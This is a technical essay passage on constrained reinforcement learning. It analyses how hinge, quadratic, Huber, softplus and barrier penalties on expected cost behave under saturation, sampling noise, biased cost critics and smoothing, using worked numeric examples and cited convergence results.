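Suppose a robot must get past a wet floor, and a detour around it takes two turns. If the robot takes neither turn, it drives over the wet floor at a cost of 0.5. If it takes both, the cost is 0. If it takes only one, it hits a wall at a cost of 1. The limit is 0.3, and the reward is the same in every case. The policy takes the first turn with probability $q$ and the second with probability $p$, whether or not it took the first. Its expected cost is

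$$J_c = 0.5 + 0.5q + 0.5p - 1.5qp.$$

The slope of the cost in $q$ is $0.5 - 1.5p$, which is positive whenever $p$ is below one third. Training that starts at $q = p = 0.3$ therefore lowers both probabilities until the robot never turns, which leaves its cost at 0.5. The constrained problem has a solution, since always taking both turns has zero cost. But every small change from never turning increases the cost, and because the reward is constant, $\kappa$ affects only how fast training gets stuck.

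Training gets stuck because the policy cannot remember whether it took the first turn. If it can remember, training from the same starting point succeeds. Taking the second turn after the first always lowers the cost, so training makes this more likely. Once it is likely enough, taking the first turn also lowers the expected cost.

Memory does not help with every set of initial probabilities. If they all start at 0.1, the probability of the first turn can reach zero before the robot has learned what to do next. After that, the robot never visits the state that follows the first turn, so it gets no gradient for its behavior there.

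### Saturated policies

Training can also be so slow that it appears to have stopped. In the running example with $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, the gradient with respect to $\theta$ is the gradient with respect to $p$ multiplied by $p(1-p)$. At $\theta = 8$, the policy takes the risk 99.97% of the time, and $p(1-p)$ is about 0.0003. With $\kappa = 2$, the penalty pushes toward safety with a gradient of only 0.0003, although the expected cost is more than three times the limit.

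The hinge objective still has a single peak, at $p = 0.3$, so this is not a true trap. With exact gradients and a step size of 1, training needs about 3,000 steps to return to the limit. A weight of 10 reduces this to about 330 steps, and a weight of 30 to about 100. But at this step size, a weight of 30 also makes the policy overshoot the limit and become far too safe, as the earlier analysis of switching showed.

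Sampling makes recovery more erratic. A batch of 1,000 episodes at $\theta = 8$ has about a 70% chance of containing no safe action. If the algorithm uses advantages, the risky action's estimated advantage in such a batch is close to zero, because the policy nearly always takes that action, so the batch produces almost no gradient. Recovery depends on the occasional batch that contains a safe action.

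Saturation also weakens any guarantee that training will find an approximate stationary point. With $\kappa = 2$, the point $\theta = 8$ satisfies a guarantee of a gradient smaller than 0.001, even though the policy there almost always breaks the per-episode equivalent of the limit.

### Guarantees of a nearly feasible stationary point

A theorem needs an assumption about the constraint's gradient to rule out points where training gets stuck while violating the constraint. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) prove such a result for a hinge penalty with a constant weight in *Single-loop Algorithms for Stochastic Non-Convex Optimization with Weakly-Convex Constraints*. Their objective and constraints may be nonconvex and have kinks, but must be weakly convex, meaning that adding a large enough multiple of the squared distance from a fixed point makes them convex. For a single constraint $h(\theta)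 \le 0$, their regularity condition requires every subgradient of $h$ to have length at least $\delta > 0$ at every point that violates the constraint.

The proof compares two forces. Beyond the limit, the penalty pushes back with a force of at least $\kappa\delta$, and the objective pulls with a force of at most $L$, its largest slope. If

$$\kappa > \frac{L + \epsilon}{\delta},$$

the net force exceeds $\epsilon$ at every point over the limit, so no such point can be stationary to within $\epsilon$. The required weight does not involve the multiplier, and it stays finite as $\epsilon$ shrinks. A squared hinge needs a weight of order $1/\epsilon$, because its force fades near the limit.

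The cosine problem violates the condition because the slope of $\sin x$ reaches zero at $\pi/2$. If $x$ could not exceed 1.4, the smallest slope of $\sin x$ would be 0.17 and the steepest slope of the objective 0.985, so any weight above 5.8, the weight that places the ridge at 1.4, would work. Yang and colleagues argue that all penalty-based methods need a condition of this kind, and that without one, first-order methods generally cannot solve the problem.

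They also suggest that if training starts within the limit and takes small steps, the condition needs to hold only in a narrow band beyond the limit. In the cosine problem, a band up to $\sin x = 0.7$ keeps the slope of the constraint above 0.71 and the pull of the objective below 0.7, so a weight of 1 is enough. This explains why training from a feasible start succeeded at $\kappa = 1$, below the global threshold. It is also a reason to start training from a policy known to be safe, though large updates could still carry the policy past the band.

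For a single constraint, the condition follows from two simpler ones. First, some point must satisfy the constraint with a margin $c$, as in the Slater condition. Second, at every violating point, the squared slope of $h$ must be at least $2\mu$ times the amount by which $h$ exceeds its minimum. Together they give $\delta = \sqrt{2c\mu}$. The robot without memory meets the first condition but not the second, because no nearby policy has a lower cost.

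With several constraints, it is enough that their gradients stay linearly independent, by a fixed margin, at every violating point. Yang and colleagues report that this held along the training path in their experiments on fairness constraints for classifiers and on continual learning. Their proof needs the regularity condition only at a point close to the final output, so the condition only has to be checked there. But a check made after training cannot guarantee in advance that training will end within the limit, and by then a designer can measure the cost directly.

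The guarantee is that the output lies close to an approximate KKT point, where the cost is nearly within the limit and the objective cannot improve much to first order without exceeding it. Such a point need not be a good solution. In the earlier example, the agent enters a room with probability $q$ and takes a risk there with probability $p$, so the expected cost is $qp$, and the limit is 0.1. The gradient of the cost has length at least 0.447 wherever $qp > 0.1$, so the regularity condition holds. This condition keeps training from stopping at an unsafe policy, but training can still get stuck at $q = p = 0$, which earns nothing and is a KKT point with a multiplier of zero.

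Saturation is the main obstacle to a neural policy meeting the theorem's conditions. In the running example, the slope of the cost in $\theta$ is $p(1-p)$, which has no positive lower bound. Restricting $\theta$ to $[-8, 8]$ restores the condition with $\delta \approx 0.0003$. The largest slope of the reward is 0.25, so the theorem requires a weight of about 750, although the true threshold is 1. The bound on training steps grows with the sixth power of the weight and with $\epsilon^{-6}$, so a small $\delta$ can make the guarantee useless even when it applies.

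The sampling assumptions also fit policies poorly. Yang and colleagues assume that, for a fixed random sample, the mean squared change in measured cost is at most a constant times the squared change in the weights. Suppose an agent takes the risky action with probability $p$, and the same random numbers decide its actions at $p = 0.30$ and $p = 0.31$. One episode in 100 switches from safe to risky, which raises its cost by 1. The mean squared change in cost is then 0.01, or 100 times the squared change in $p$. If $p$ changes by only 0.001, the ratio is 1,000, and it keeps growing as the change shrinks, so no constant works.

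An algorithm can avoid the jumps by weighting each recorded action by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, as P3O does. The reweighted cost varies smoothly with the network's weights, but it becomes unreliable as the policy moves away from the one that collected the data. The theorem then applies to one update at a time and gives little information about where a long sequence of updates ends.

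### Global convergence through hidden convexity

A stronger guarantee is possible if the problem is convex in the occupancy measure and small changes in occupancy correspond to small changes in the network's weights, a condition usually called hidden convexity. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* uses it to prove that the last policy in training, not just an average over training, is nearly optimal and nearly within the limit.

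Suppose the current policy has occupancy measure $\rho$, the best policy has $\rho^*$, and the penalized objectives of the two differ by $G$. Because the objective is concave in occupancy, moving a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from $\rho$ to $\rho^*$ closes at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the difference. If weights that differ by a distance of at most $\mu\alpha\lVert\rho^*-\rho\rVert$ produce the new occupancy measure, the objective rises by at least $\alpha G$ over that distance. The gradient with respect to the weights must therefore have length at least

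$$\frac{G}{\mu\,\lVert\rho^*-\rho\rVert}.$$

So the gradient can be zero only at a global optimum. The constant $\mu$ measures how far the weights must move to produce a given change in behavior, and saturation makes it large. The running example has $\theta = 8$ and a hinge of weight 2. There, $G$ is 0.7, the distance between occupancy measures is 0.99, and $\mu$ is about 2,100. The formula gives 0.0003, which matches the actual gradient.

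The cosine problem cannot have hidden convexity, because its perturbation function $v$ is not concave. A change of variables cannot alter $v$, which depends only on the achievable pairs of objective and constraint values.

The theorem makes four main assumptions:

- The policy is a softmax over action scores, and the scores are smooth functions of the weights.
- Near every setting of the weights, the map from weights to occupancy is one-to-one, its inverse changes at a bounded rate, and a small step toward the optimal occupancy stays within the region that the inverse covers.
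- The objective and the constraint are smooth functions of the occupancy measure.
- Strong duality holds for the problem over network weights.

Even without strong duality, the method comes within $\epsilon$ of the best value of the penalized objective for any penalty weight. If strong duality holds and the weight is large enough, this guarantee implies separate bounds on reward and cost. Because the penalty is quadratic, the weight must grow as $1/\epsilon$. With a multiplier of 1, the formula gives a weight of about $5.5/\epsilon$, or 546 for $\epsilon = 0.01$.

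This weight increases the number of samples needed. A larger weight makes the objective more sharply curved, which requires smaller steps, and amplifies errors in the estimated cost, which requires larger batches. The bound requires on the order of $\epsilon^{-2}$ iterations with $\epsilon^{-4}$ episodes each, or $\epsilon^{-6}$ episodes in total, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving $\epsilon$ multiplies the total by 64, and at $\epsilon = 0.01$ the total is $10^{12}$ before constants. According to the paper, the batch size is probably larger than necessary in practice.

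The result does not establish convergence for a hinge with sampled gradients. The argument that the gradient vanishes only at the optimum still applies, because the hinge objective is also concave in occupancy. But the convergence proof for sampled gradients relies on smoothness, and the hinge is not smooth at its kink. The paper analyzes non-smooth penalties in an appendix, for deterministic problems.

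**What a network would have to satisfy.** The paper verifies the assumption about the occupancy map for a table with one score for each state and action. It fixes one action's score at zero in each state, because adding a constant to every score in a state leaves the policy unchanged and would make the map many-to-one. It also restricts the scores to between $-R$ and $R$ and requires every state to have a positive probability of starting an episode. This last requirement addresses the problem the robot with memory had when it stopped visiting the state after its first turn.

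A typical network violates the assumption as stated. A grid with 16 cells and four actions has 48 free action probabilities, while a network with two hidden layers of 64 units has more than 5,000 weights. Many nearby weight settings give the same policy, so the map cannot be one-to-one even locally. A network with fewer than 48 weights might avoid this, but its possible occupancy measures generally form a curved surface, and a step toward the optimum leaves that surface.

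However, the proof doesn't require the full assumption. It uses the inverse only to find nearby weights that produce the desired mixture of occupancies, and other weights can produce the same mixture. A large network on a small problem could plausibly meet this weaker condition, if training can adjust its action probabilities in each state almost independently. On a large problem, the network has to generalize across states, so changing its behavior in one state changes it in others. The robot without memory is an extreme case. It can represent a policy that takes both turns and a policy that takes neither, but it cannot represent a mixture that takes both turns in half of the episodes and neither in the other half.

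Even for a table, the constants can be very large. In the running example, limiting $\theta$ to $[-R, R]$ gives $\mu^2 \approx 245$ for $R = 3$ and about 4.4 million for $R = 8$. The factor $\mu^2$ multiplies both the number of iterations and the batch size. When the best policy is nearly deterministic, $R$ must grow like $\log(1/\epsilon)$ for the table to approximate it, and in the running example $\mu$ then grows like $1/\epsilon$. The paper treats $\mu$ as a constant and states a total of $\epsilon^{-6}$ episodes for this case, but including the growth of $\mu$ would raise the bound to about $\epsilon^{-10}$.

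The paper also tests the method with neural networks on continuous control tasks, which it describes as beyond its theory. In one task, a cart must swing up a pole while keeping its position within a cost limit. Over the last 500 epochs of five runs, 94% of the saved policies exceeded the limit by at most 0.01, compared with 53% for a tuned primal-dual method. The policies kept the pole up for more than 60 steps in 86% of cases, compared with 42% for the primal-dual method. This is good evidence that training can end near the limit when none of the theorem's assumptions has been verified. It doesn't show that the policies are close to optimal, because the optimal value for this task is unknown.

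## The bias from applying a hinge to sampled costs

When training estimates expected cost from a batch of episodes, a weight $\kappa$ above $\lambda^*$ is no longer enough for the hinge penalty to hold the policy at the limit. The policy settles over the limit if $\kappa$ is between $\lambda^*$ and $2\lambda^*$, and below it if $\kappa$ is larger. Its distance from the limit is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size.

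### Why sampling raises the average penalty

By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function's values is at least the function's value at the average. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) illustrates this with a quantity that is 0 or 2 with equal chance. Its average is 1, and the square of that average is also 1, but the average of the squares is 2.

The hinge is also convex. Let $\hat J_c$ be an unbiased estimate of $J_c$. The sampled penalty $\max(0, \hat J_c - d)$ is never below 0 and never below $\hat J_c - d$, so its average is at least 0 and at least $J_c - d$. Therefore

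$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0, \hat J_c - d)\big] \;\ge\; \max(0, J_c - d).$$

Suppose the policy in the running example has $p = 0.3$, exactly at the limit, and each batch contains 100 episodes. A batch with 35 risky episodes has an estimated excess of 0.05. A batch with 25 risky episodes has a penalty of zero, not $-0.05$, so it does not cancel the first batch's penalty.

The size of the bias depends on the error in the estimate. Let $m = J_c - d$ be the true excess, and suppose the error is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$. The estimated excess is $m + \sigma Z$, where $Z$ is a standard normal variable with density $\phi$ and cumulative distribution $\Phi$. The penalty is positive when $Z > -m/\sigma$, so its average is

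$$\int_{-m/\sigma}^{\infty} (m + \sigma z)\,\phi(z)\,dz \;=\; m\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{\sigma}\right) + \sigma\,\phi\!\left(\frac{m}{\sigma}\right).$$

The second term follows because the integral of $z\phi(z)$ from $a$ to infinity is $\phi(a)$. At the limit, the true penalty is zero but the hinge averages $0.399\sigma$. The bias falls to $0.083\sigma$ when the policy's expected cost is one standard deviation above or below the limit, and to $0.008\sigma$ at two. In the running example, $\sigma = \sqrt{0.3 \times 0.7/100} \approx 0.046$, so the average penalty at the limit is $0.018\kappa$.

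### Where training settles

Noise makes the penalty too large on average, but it can make the policy either too cautious or not cautious enough. This is because training follows the gradient, which noise can bias in either direction.

Suppose the algorithm uses one batch to decide whether the penalty is on, and an independent batch to estimate the gradient of the cost. The penalty is on with probability $\Phi(m/\sigma)$, so the average update is

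$$\nabla J_r - \kappa\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{\sigma}\right)\nabla J_c.$$

Without noise, the weight on cost jumps from 0 to $\kappa$ at the limit, but with noise it rises gradually and equals $\kappa/2$ there. Noise therefore weakens the penalty just above the limit and adds an unnecessary one just below it.

Training settles where the average update is zero. Near a constrained optimum on the limit, $\nabla J_r = \lambda^*\nabla J_c$, so the condition is

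$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{\sigma}\right) = \frac{\lambda^*}{\kappa}.$$

Without noise, this ratio is the share of steps on which the policy exceeds the limit. With noise, the policy settles at a distance from the limit that makes the same share of batches appear to exceed it.

With $\kappa = 1.25$ in the running example, 80% of batches must exceed the limit, so the policy's expected cost settles about $0.84\sigma$ above it, near $p = 0.34$. With $\kappa = 10$, 10% of batches may exceed the limit, and the expected cost settles about $1.28\sigma$ below it, near $p = 0.24$. Without noise, the penalty is exact at both weights. The table shows the values for several batch sizes, with $\sigma$ recalculated at each $p$.

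| Weight κ | Share of batches with penalty | p, 100 episodes | p, 1,000 episodes | p, 10,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 80% | 0.340 | 0.312 | 0.304 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.245 | 0.282 | 0.294 |
| 30 | 3.3% | 0.224 | 0.274 | 0.292 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.206 | 0.267 | 0.289 |

Only $\kappa = 2\lambda^*$ puts the policy at the limit for every batch size. Using that weight requires knowing $\lambda^*$, whereas exact penalties were appealing because a designer needed only a weight above $\lambda^*$. Choosing a weight that is far too large does less harm than one might expect, because the shift grows slowly with $\kappa$. Increasing $\kappa$ from 10 to 100 moves the policy only from 0.245 to 0.206.

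A policy that settles below the cost limit gives up reward. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a small policy change can turn a fraction of the unused cost budget into reward if the reward and cost gradients point partly in the same direction. To first order, the gain is the budget used times $\langle \nabla J_r, \nabla J_c\rangle/\lVert\nabla J_c\rVert^2$. This ratio equals $\lambda^*$ when $\nabla J_r = \lambda^*\nabla J_c$. At $\kappa = 10$ with 100 episodes, the unused budget is 0.055, so the policy loses 0.055, or 18%, of the possible reward of 0.3.

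The loss could be larger in longer tasks with small batches. Suppose the limit is 25 per episode, the cost of an episode has a standard deviation of 25, and each batch has 20 episodes. Then $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the batch's average cost, is 5.6, and a penalty weight ten times the multiplier would hold the average cost near 18.

### How far the approximation holds

The Gaussian formula ignores that a batch of 100 episodes can have an average cost of exactly 0.30, which counts as within the limit. An exact binomial calculation raises both settling points by about 0.005, to 0.345 and 0.25. Keeping $\sigma$ fixed at 0.046 instead of recalculating it gives 0.339 and 0.241, and neither change matters much.

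The Gaussian assumption fails badly when costs are rare and severe. Suppose an episode costs 30 with a small probability and nothing otherwise, each unit of expected cost still earns one unit of reward, and the limit is 0.3. A policy at the limit then has one costly episode per hundred on average. A batch of 100 episodes exceeds the limit only if at least two are costly, which happens 26% of the time. With $\kappa = 2$, the policy settles where the penalty is on half the time, at an expected cost of about 0.50. This is 68% over the limit, whereas the Gaussian formula predicts no shift. Many batches contain no costly episode, so the algorithm often treats an unsafe policy as safe.

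The calculation also assumes that updates are small enough that the policy barely changes between batches. Larger steps add the overshoot that a steep penalty causes even without noise. Finally, it assumes that reward per unit of cost is constant near the limit, as in the running example. When it varies, the slope of the perturbation function $v$ at the settling point replaces $\lambda^*$.

Because of this, noise does not move every solution. With the third action from the earlier example, $v$ has slope 2 below a limit of 0.3 and 0.57 above it. If the measured costs have Gaussian noise, the average weight on cost at the limit is $\kappa/2$. The limit remains optimal when $\kappa/2$ is between 0.57 and 2, so every $\kappa$ from 1.14 to 4 still gives the correct solution.

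### One batch for the switch and the gradient

Many algorithms use the same episodes to decide whether the penalty is on and to estimate the gradient of the cost. The two estimates then have related errors. In the running example, the simplest policy-gradient estimate of the slope of $J_c$ in $p$ is the share of risky episodes in the batch divided by $p$. Its average is 1, which is correct. But the penalty is on only when the batch contains many risky episodes, and in those batches the estimated slope is too large. The average weight on cost becomes

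$$\kappa\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{\sigma}\right) + \frac{\sigma}{p}\,\phi\!\left(\frac{m}{\sigma}\right)\right].$$

At the limit, this is $0.56\kappa$ instead of $0.5\kappa$. The policy settles at 0.333 instead of 0.340 for $\kappa = 1.25$, and at 0.239 instead of 0.245 for $\kappa = 10$.

The dependence makes this policy slightly safer, but it may not do so in other settings. If the algorithm subtracts the average cost from each episode's cost, as advantage-based methods do, the extra term is multiplied by $(1-2p)/(1-p)$. This makes it 43% smaller at $p = 0.3$ and changes its sign when $p$ exceeds one half.

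*Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* also uses one batch for both purposes. It controls the resulting bias for its quadratic penalty with batch sizes that grow with $(\kappa/\epsilon)^2$, but its bound relies on smoothness and so does not transfer to a hinge.

P3O's error analysis leaves out this bias. Zhang and colleagues bound only the error from keeping the visited states fixed, and their bound contains no term for the number of episodes.

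P3O also takes several steps on each batch. If these steps reach the peak of the estimated objective, the new policy's *estimated* cost equals the limit. In the running example, a batch that overestimates the cost by 0.04 leads to a policy near $p = 0.26$, and one that underestimates it by 0.04 leads to $p = 0.34$. Any weight above 1 gives about the same result. Across many updates the policies average about 0.3, but each one misses the limit by the error of its own batch, and about half exceed it. Small steps give a more stable policy with a consistent bias, while large steps remove most of the bias but make the final policy depend on the error of the last batch.

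### Larger batches, separate samples and multi-level estimates

A larger batch is the simplest remedy, but halving the shift takes four times as many episodes. With $\kappa = 10$, bringing the running example within 0.005 of the limit takes about 13,700 episodes per update.

The same bias arises when a nonlinear function combines several expected rewards. *Joint Optimization of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Policy Gradient Based Algorithm* (2021) shows that REINFORCE, the standard policy-gradient estimator, cannot directly give an unbiased gradient in this setting, and proposes an estimator whose bias falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$ with $n$ trajectories. Ganesh and Aggarwal (2026), in *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, study any concave function $f$ of the expected returns, which includes the hinge objective with $J_r$ and $J_c$ as the returns.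 They prove that the bias for a batch of $B$ trajectories is at most of order $1/\sqrt{B}$ if the derivative of $f$ changes at a bounded rate, and of order $1/B$ if the second derivative also changes at a bounded rate.

The hinge meets neither condition because its derivative jumps, and the squared hinge meets only the first. With a hinge, the penalty is wrongly on or off whenever the batch estimate falls on the wrong side of the limit, which happens with probability $\Phi(-|m|/\sigma)$. This probability falls very quickly with batch size if the policy stays a fixed distance from the limit. But at the limit, the penalty is on half the time for any batch size. The distance from the limit at which the policy settles falls as $1/\sqrt{B}$.

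Ganesh and Aggarwal estimate the returns and the gradient from separate batches. For a hinge, this removes the dependence between the two estimates and simplifies the analysis, but the algorithm can still be wrong about whether the cost exceeds the limit. In this example, splitting 100 episodes into two sets of 50 also raises $\sigma$ by 41%. The policy then settles at 0.357 for $\kappa = 1.25$ and at 0.224 for $\kappa = 10$. Both results are worse than if all 100 episodes had been used for both estimates, because they are farther from the limit.

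Their main remedy is a multi-level Monte Carlo estimator, which has the low bias of a large batch but needs few trajectories on average. At each update, the algorithm works as follows:

1. It draws a random level $q$ with probability $2^{-q}$ and collects $2^q$ trajectories, or just one if $2^q$ exceeds a maximum $B_{\max}$.
2. It computes the derivative of $f$ from one trajectory.
3. If $2^q$ is within the maximum, it adds a correction of $2^q$ times the difference between the derivative computed from all $2^q$ trajectories and the derivative computed from the first half of them.

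The corrections telescope when averaged over the random level, so the estimate has the same expectation as one from $B_{\max}$ trajectories. The average number of trajectories grows only with $\log B_{\max}$. For smooth functions, this reduces the total number of samples from order $\epsilon^{-4}$ to order $\epsilon^{-2}$. However, the estimate's variance grows with $\log B_{\max}$, whereas the variance of an ordinary batch estimate falls as $1/B$.

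The variance is much higher for a hinge. At the limit, the penalty is on for only one of the full set and its first half about a quarter of the time, however many trajectories they contain. Each such case adds or subtracts $2^q\kappa$, so the variance is about $\kappa^2 B_{\max}/2$. With $\kappa = 10$ and $B_{\max} = 1{,}024$, the method uses only about ten trajectories per update on average, but the estimated weight has a standard deviation of more than 200, although the true weight is between 0 and 10. The method therefore works poorly for a hinge near the limit, where training spends most of its time.

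### Running estimates of the cost

An algorithm can also reuse earlier batches by keeping a running average, where each new estimate is $(1-\gamma)$ times the old one plus $\gamma$ times the new batch average. With $\gamma = 0.1$, this reduces the standard deviation by a factor of 4.4, as if each batch were 19 times larger. If the policy moves slowly, the running example with $\kappa = 10$ then settles near 0.287 instead of 0.245, with no extra episodes.

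However, a running average lags behind the policy. The data in this one are about nine updates old on average. If $p$ rises by 0.001 per update, the estimate is about 0.009 too low when the policy reaches the limit, so the policy overshoots by about that much before the penalty turns on.

Yang and colleagues correct the lag by also measuring how the constraint changes between updates. They state that the naive approach, which plugs a batch estimate into the hinge, has no convergence guarantee for this kind of nested problem. For a single constraint, their estimate $u$ follows the rule

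$$u_{t+1} = \hat h_t(\theta_t) + (1-\gamma)\big(u_t - \hat h_t(\theta_{t-1})\big),$$

where $\hat h_t(\theta)$ is the excess cost of the weights $\theta$ measured on batch $t$. The same batch evaluates the old and new weights, so much of its sampling error cancels in the difference. The algorithm decides whether the penalty is on from $u_t$, which it computed before drawing the current batch, and uses the current batch for the gradient. It therefore avoids the direct dependence between the two without splitting the batch.

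The theory requires a very long memory, with $\gamma$ proportional to $\epsilon^4/\kappa^4$. For $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\kappa = 10$, this is $10^{-8}$ before constants. In practice, they tune these settings. They accept that the estimate may fluctuate around zero near the limit, but report seeing no instability in constraint satisfaction in their experiments.

Liu and Xu (2025), in *A SPIDER-Type Stochastic Subgradient Method for Expectation-Constrained Nonconvex Nonsmooth Optimization*, explain that the hinge is hard to estimate because its gradient depends on the sign of the excess, and a sampled sign can be wrong even when the estimate is very close to the true value. They use a variance-reduction method called SPIDER, which periodically measures the constraint on a large batch and adds up small measured changes between those batches. They also replace the jump in the gradient with a short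 ramp, which changes the penalty.

Their method needs on the order of $\epsilon^{-4}$ sampled gradients but $\epsilon^{-6}$ sampled constraint values, so most of the sampling goes into measuring the constraint. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, ignoring constants, that is 100 constraint values for every gradient. *Stochastic Momentum Methods for Non-smooth Non-Convex Finite-Sum Coupled Compositional Optimization* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines running estimates, momentum and a smoothed hinge, and reduces the number of iterations from order $\epsilon^{-6}$ to $\epsilon^{-5}$.

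These methods fit supervised learning better than reinforcement learning. Liu and Xu's experiments are on classification, where an algorithm can apply the old and new weights to the same data point. In reinforcement learning, an episode shows only what happened under the policy that produced it. To estimate the previous policy's cost from that episode, the algorithm must reweight it, as P3O does with single actions, and the estimate becomes noisy when episodes are long. A second method from Chen, Wang and colleagues avoids comparing the old and new weights on the same sample, but it also assumes a fixed data distribution, and the distribution of episodes changes with the policy.

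### Learned cost critics

A cost critic pools information from many batches, so its estimates vary less than a batch average, but it can have a bias of its own, usually toward underestimating cost. When the penalty is active, training favors actions with low estimated cost, including those whose cost the critic underestimates by chance. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) points out that this happens even if the critic's errors average to zero. Critics that learn from their own predictions then spread the error to other states. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found severe underestimation and poor constraint satisfaction in SAC-Lag, a standard algorithm that learns from stored data and adjusts a multiplier.

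Errors of this kind do more damage in the cost critic than in the reward critic. Adding the same error to every action's reward estimate doesn't change the ranking of actions, so it doesn't change the policy, but if the cost critic is too low by the same amount everywhere, the algorithm compares an underestimate of the cost with the limit.

In the hinge formula, a critic that underestimates the cost by $b$ moves the settling point up by about $b$:

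$$m = b + \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\lambda^*}{\kappa}\right).$$

More data reduces $\sigma$ but may not reduce $b$. In the running example with $b = 0.03$ and $\kappa = 10$, if the estimate is as noisy as one from a batch of 100 episodes, the policy settles near 0.273, because the noise shifts it down by more than the critic's bias shifts it up. If the estimate is as precise as one from a batch of 10,000, the policy settles near 0.324, over the limit, because reducing the noise has removed an unintended safety margin.

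The usual remedy is to overestimate the cost on purpose. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses an upper confidence bound on the cost. *Don't Trade Off Safety* computes such a bound by taking the mean of several critics' estimates and adding a multiple of their standard deviation. It acknowledges that this leaves fewer policies to choose from.

### Evidence from reinforcement learning

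A limited literature search found no paper that measures the bias of a sampled hinge in reinforcement learning. The closest measurements are of bias in cost critics. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) plots the estimated cost minus the true cost during training on navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25. The bias approaches zero for its method, MICE, which adds an extra cost based on a memory. Replacing that extra cost with a constant of 5 gave more violations than a constant of 3, so a larger correction was not always safer.

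A direct test of the hinge would take little compute. An experimenter could train with several weights and batch sizes, then measure each final policy's cost on a large set of new episodes. If the Gaussian calculation is right, the final cost should cross the limit near $\kappa = 2\lambda^*$, and its distance from the limit should halve when the batch is four times larger. The test could also show how much of the excessive caution that Belouadah and colleagues report comes from sampling noise. Overshoot from large steps also makes policies too cautious, but that effect should persist as the batch grows.

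## Smoothing the penalty and the exactness it costs

Many algorithms smooth the kink in the hinge penalty, which suits stochastic gradient methods better but moves the best policy's expected cost away from the limit. A designer can calculate this offset. When each batch has only a few hundred episodes, a narrow smoothing usually adds less error than sampling does.

### Why the kink slows training

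A small gradient normally indicates that an optimizer has reached a solution, but this test fails near a kink. Yang and colleagues illustrate the problem by minimizing $|x|$. The slope is 1 or $-1$ everywhere except at the solution, so even $x = 0.000001$ fails a test that requires a slope magnitude below 1. Theorems about such problems therefore guarantee only a point close to another point that passes the test.

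A kink also magnifies errors in the measured cost, because a tiny error near the limit can switch the whole weight $\kappa$ on or off. If the weight instead rises along a ramp of width $\nu$, an error of 0.001 changes it by at most $0.001\kappa/\nu$. With $\kappa = 10$ and $\nu = 0.1$, that is at most 0.1.

Smoothness also matters for momentum and Adam, the standard methods for training large networks. Both average recent gradients, and their convergence proofs usually assume that the gradient changes gradually. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a vision-language model on driving images under limits on how much it could forget. They left the plain hinge method out of the comparison because its simpler updates failed to train the network.

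### Where smooth penalties settle

Let $x = J_c - d$ be the excess cost. Near a constrained optimum on the limit, one more unit of expected cost increases reward by $\lambda^*$, so training on a smooth penalty settles where the penalty's slope equals $\lambda^*$. This condition gives the offset from the limit for each common smooth penalty.

The quadratic penalty $\kappa\max(0,x)^2$ has slope $2\kappa x$ above the limit, so the policy overshoots by $\lambda^*/(2\kappa)$.

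The Huber-type penalty is quadratic just above the limit and linear beyond that:

$$\kappa H_\nu(x), \qquad H_\nu(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & x < 0,\\ x^2/(2\nu) & 0 \le x \le \nu,\\ x - \nu/2 & x > \nu.\end{cases}$$

The smoothed penalty's slope rises from 0 to $\kappa$ as $x$ goes from 0 to $\nu$, and equals $\lambda^*$ at $x = \nu\lambda^*/\kappa$. In the running example, with $\nu = 0.1$ and $\kappa = 2$, the policy settles at $p = 0.35$, an overshoot of 0.05. The weight $\kappa$ must still exceed $\lambda^*$, because otherwise the slope never rises above $\lambda^*$.

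The softplus penalty is $\kappa\tau\ln(1 + e^{x/\tau})$, where the temperature $\tau$ sets how gradual the bend is. Its slope is $\kappa$ times a sigmoid of $x/\tau$, so the policy settles at

$$x = \tau\ln\frac{\lambda^*}{\kappa - \lambda^*}.$$

This solution's expected cost is exactly at the limit when $\kappa = 2\lambda^*$, above it when $\kappa$ is smaller, and below it when $\kappa$ is larger. Noise in the measured cost smooths a plain hinge penalty in the same way, and the expected cost is again at the limit when $\kappa = 2\lambda^*$.

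Softplus and Huber differ because they bend in different places. *Smoothing ℓ1-exact penalty method for intrinsically constrained Riemannian optimization problems* (Birgin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) uses the identity $\max(0,x) = (x + |x|)/2$ to turn any smooth version of $|x|$ into a smooth hinge. Its Huber version of $|x|$ gives a ramp centred on the limit, while the ramp in the Huber penalty above starts at the limit. For a total width of 0.1 and $\kappa = 10$, the centred ramp puts the policy at 0.26 and the ramp that starts at the limit puts it at 0.31.

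A smoothed penalty whose bend is centred on the limit can remain exact over a range of weights if the perturbation function $v$ has a corner at the limit. With the third action from earlier, softplus keeps the policy at 0.3 for every weight from 1.14 to 4, the same range as a noisy hinge. The one-sided Huber penalty has slope zero at the limit, so the policy exceeds the limit at every weight.

The log barrier $-\frac{1}{t}\ln(-x)$ is defined only below the cost limit and rises to infinity as the cost approaches it. A larger $t$ keeps the barrier near zero until the cost is closer to the limit. The barrier's slope is $1/(t|x|)$, so the policy settles at $x = -1/(t\lambda^*)$, always on the safe side. *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the barrier with a straight line of slope $t$ above $x = -1/t^2$, so its algorithm,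 PCPO, can start from an unsafe policy.

PCPO's guarantee bounds the duality gap by $m/t$, where $m$ is the number of limits, plus a term for an exploration bonus that the algorithm adds near the limit. The first term is tight in the running example, where the policy loses exactly $1/t$ in reward. Increasing $t$ does not shrink the second term. The standard argument for $m/t$ treats the barrier's slope as a multiplier and requires the policy to maximize the Lagrangian at that multiplier. P3O's theorem relies on the same step, which can fail for network weights.

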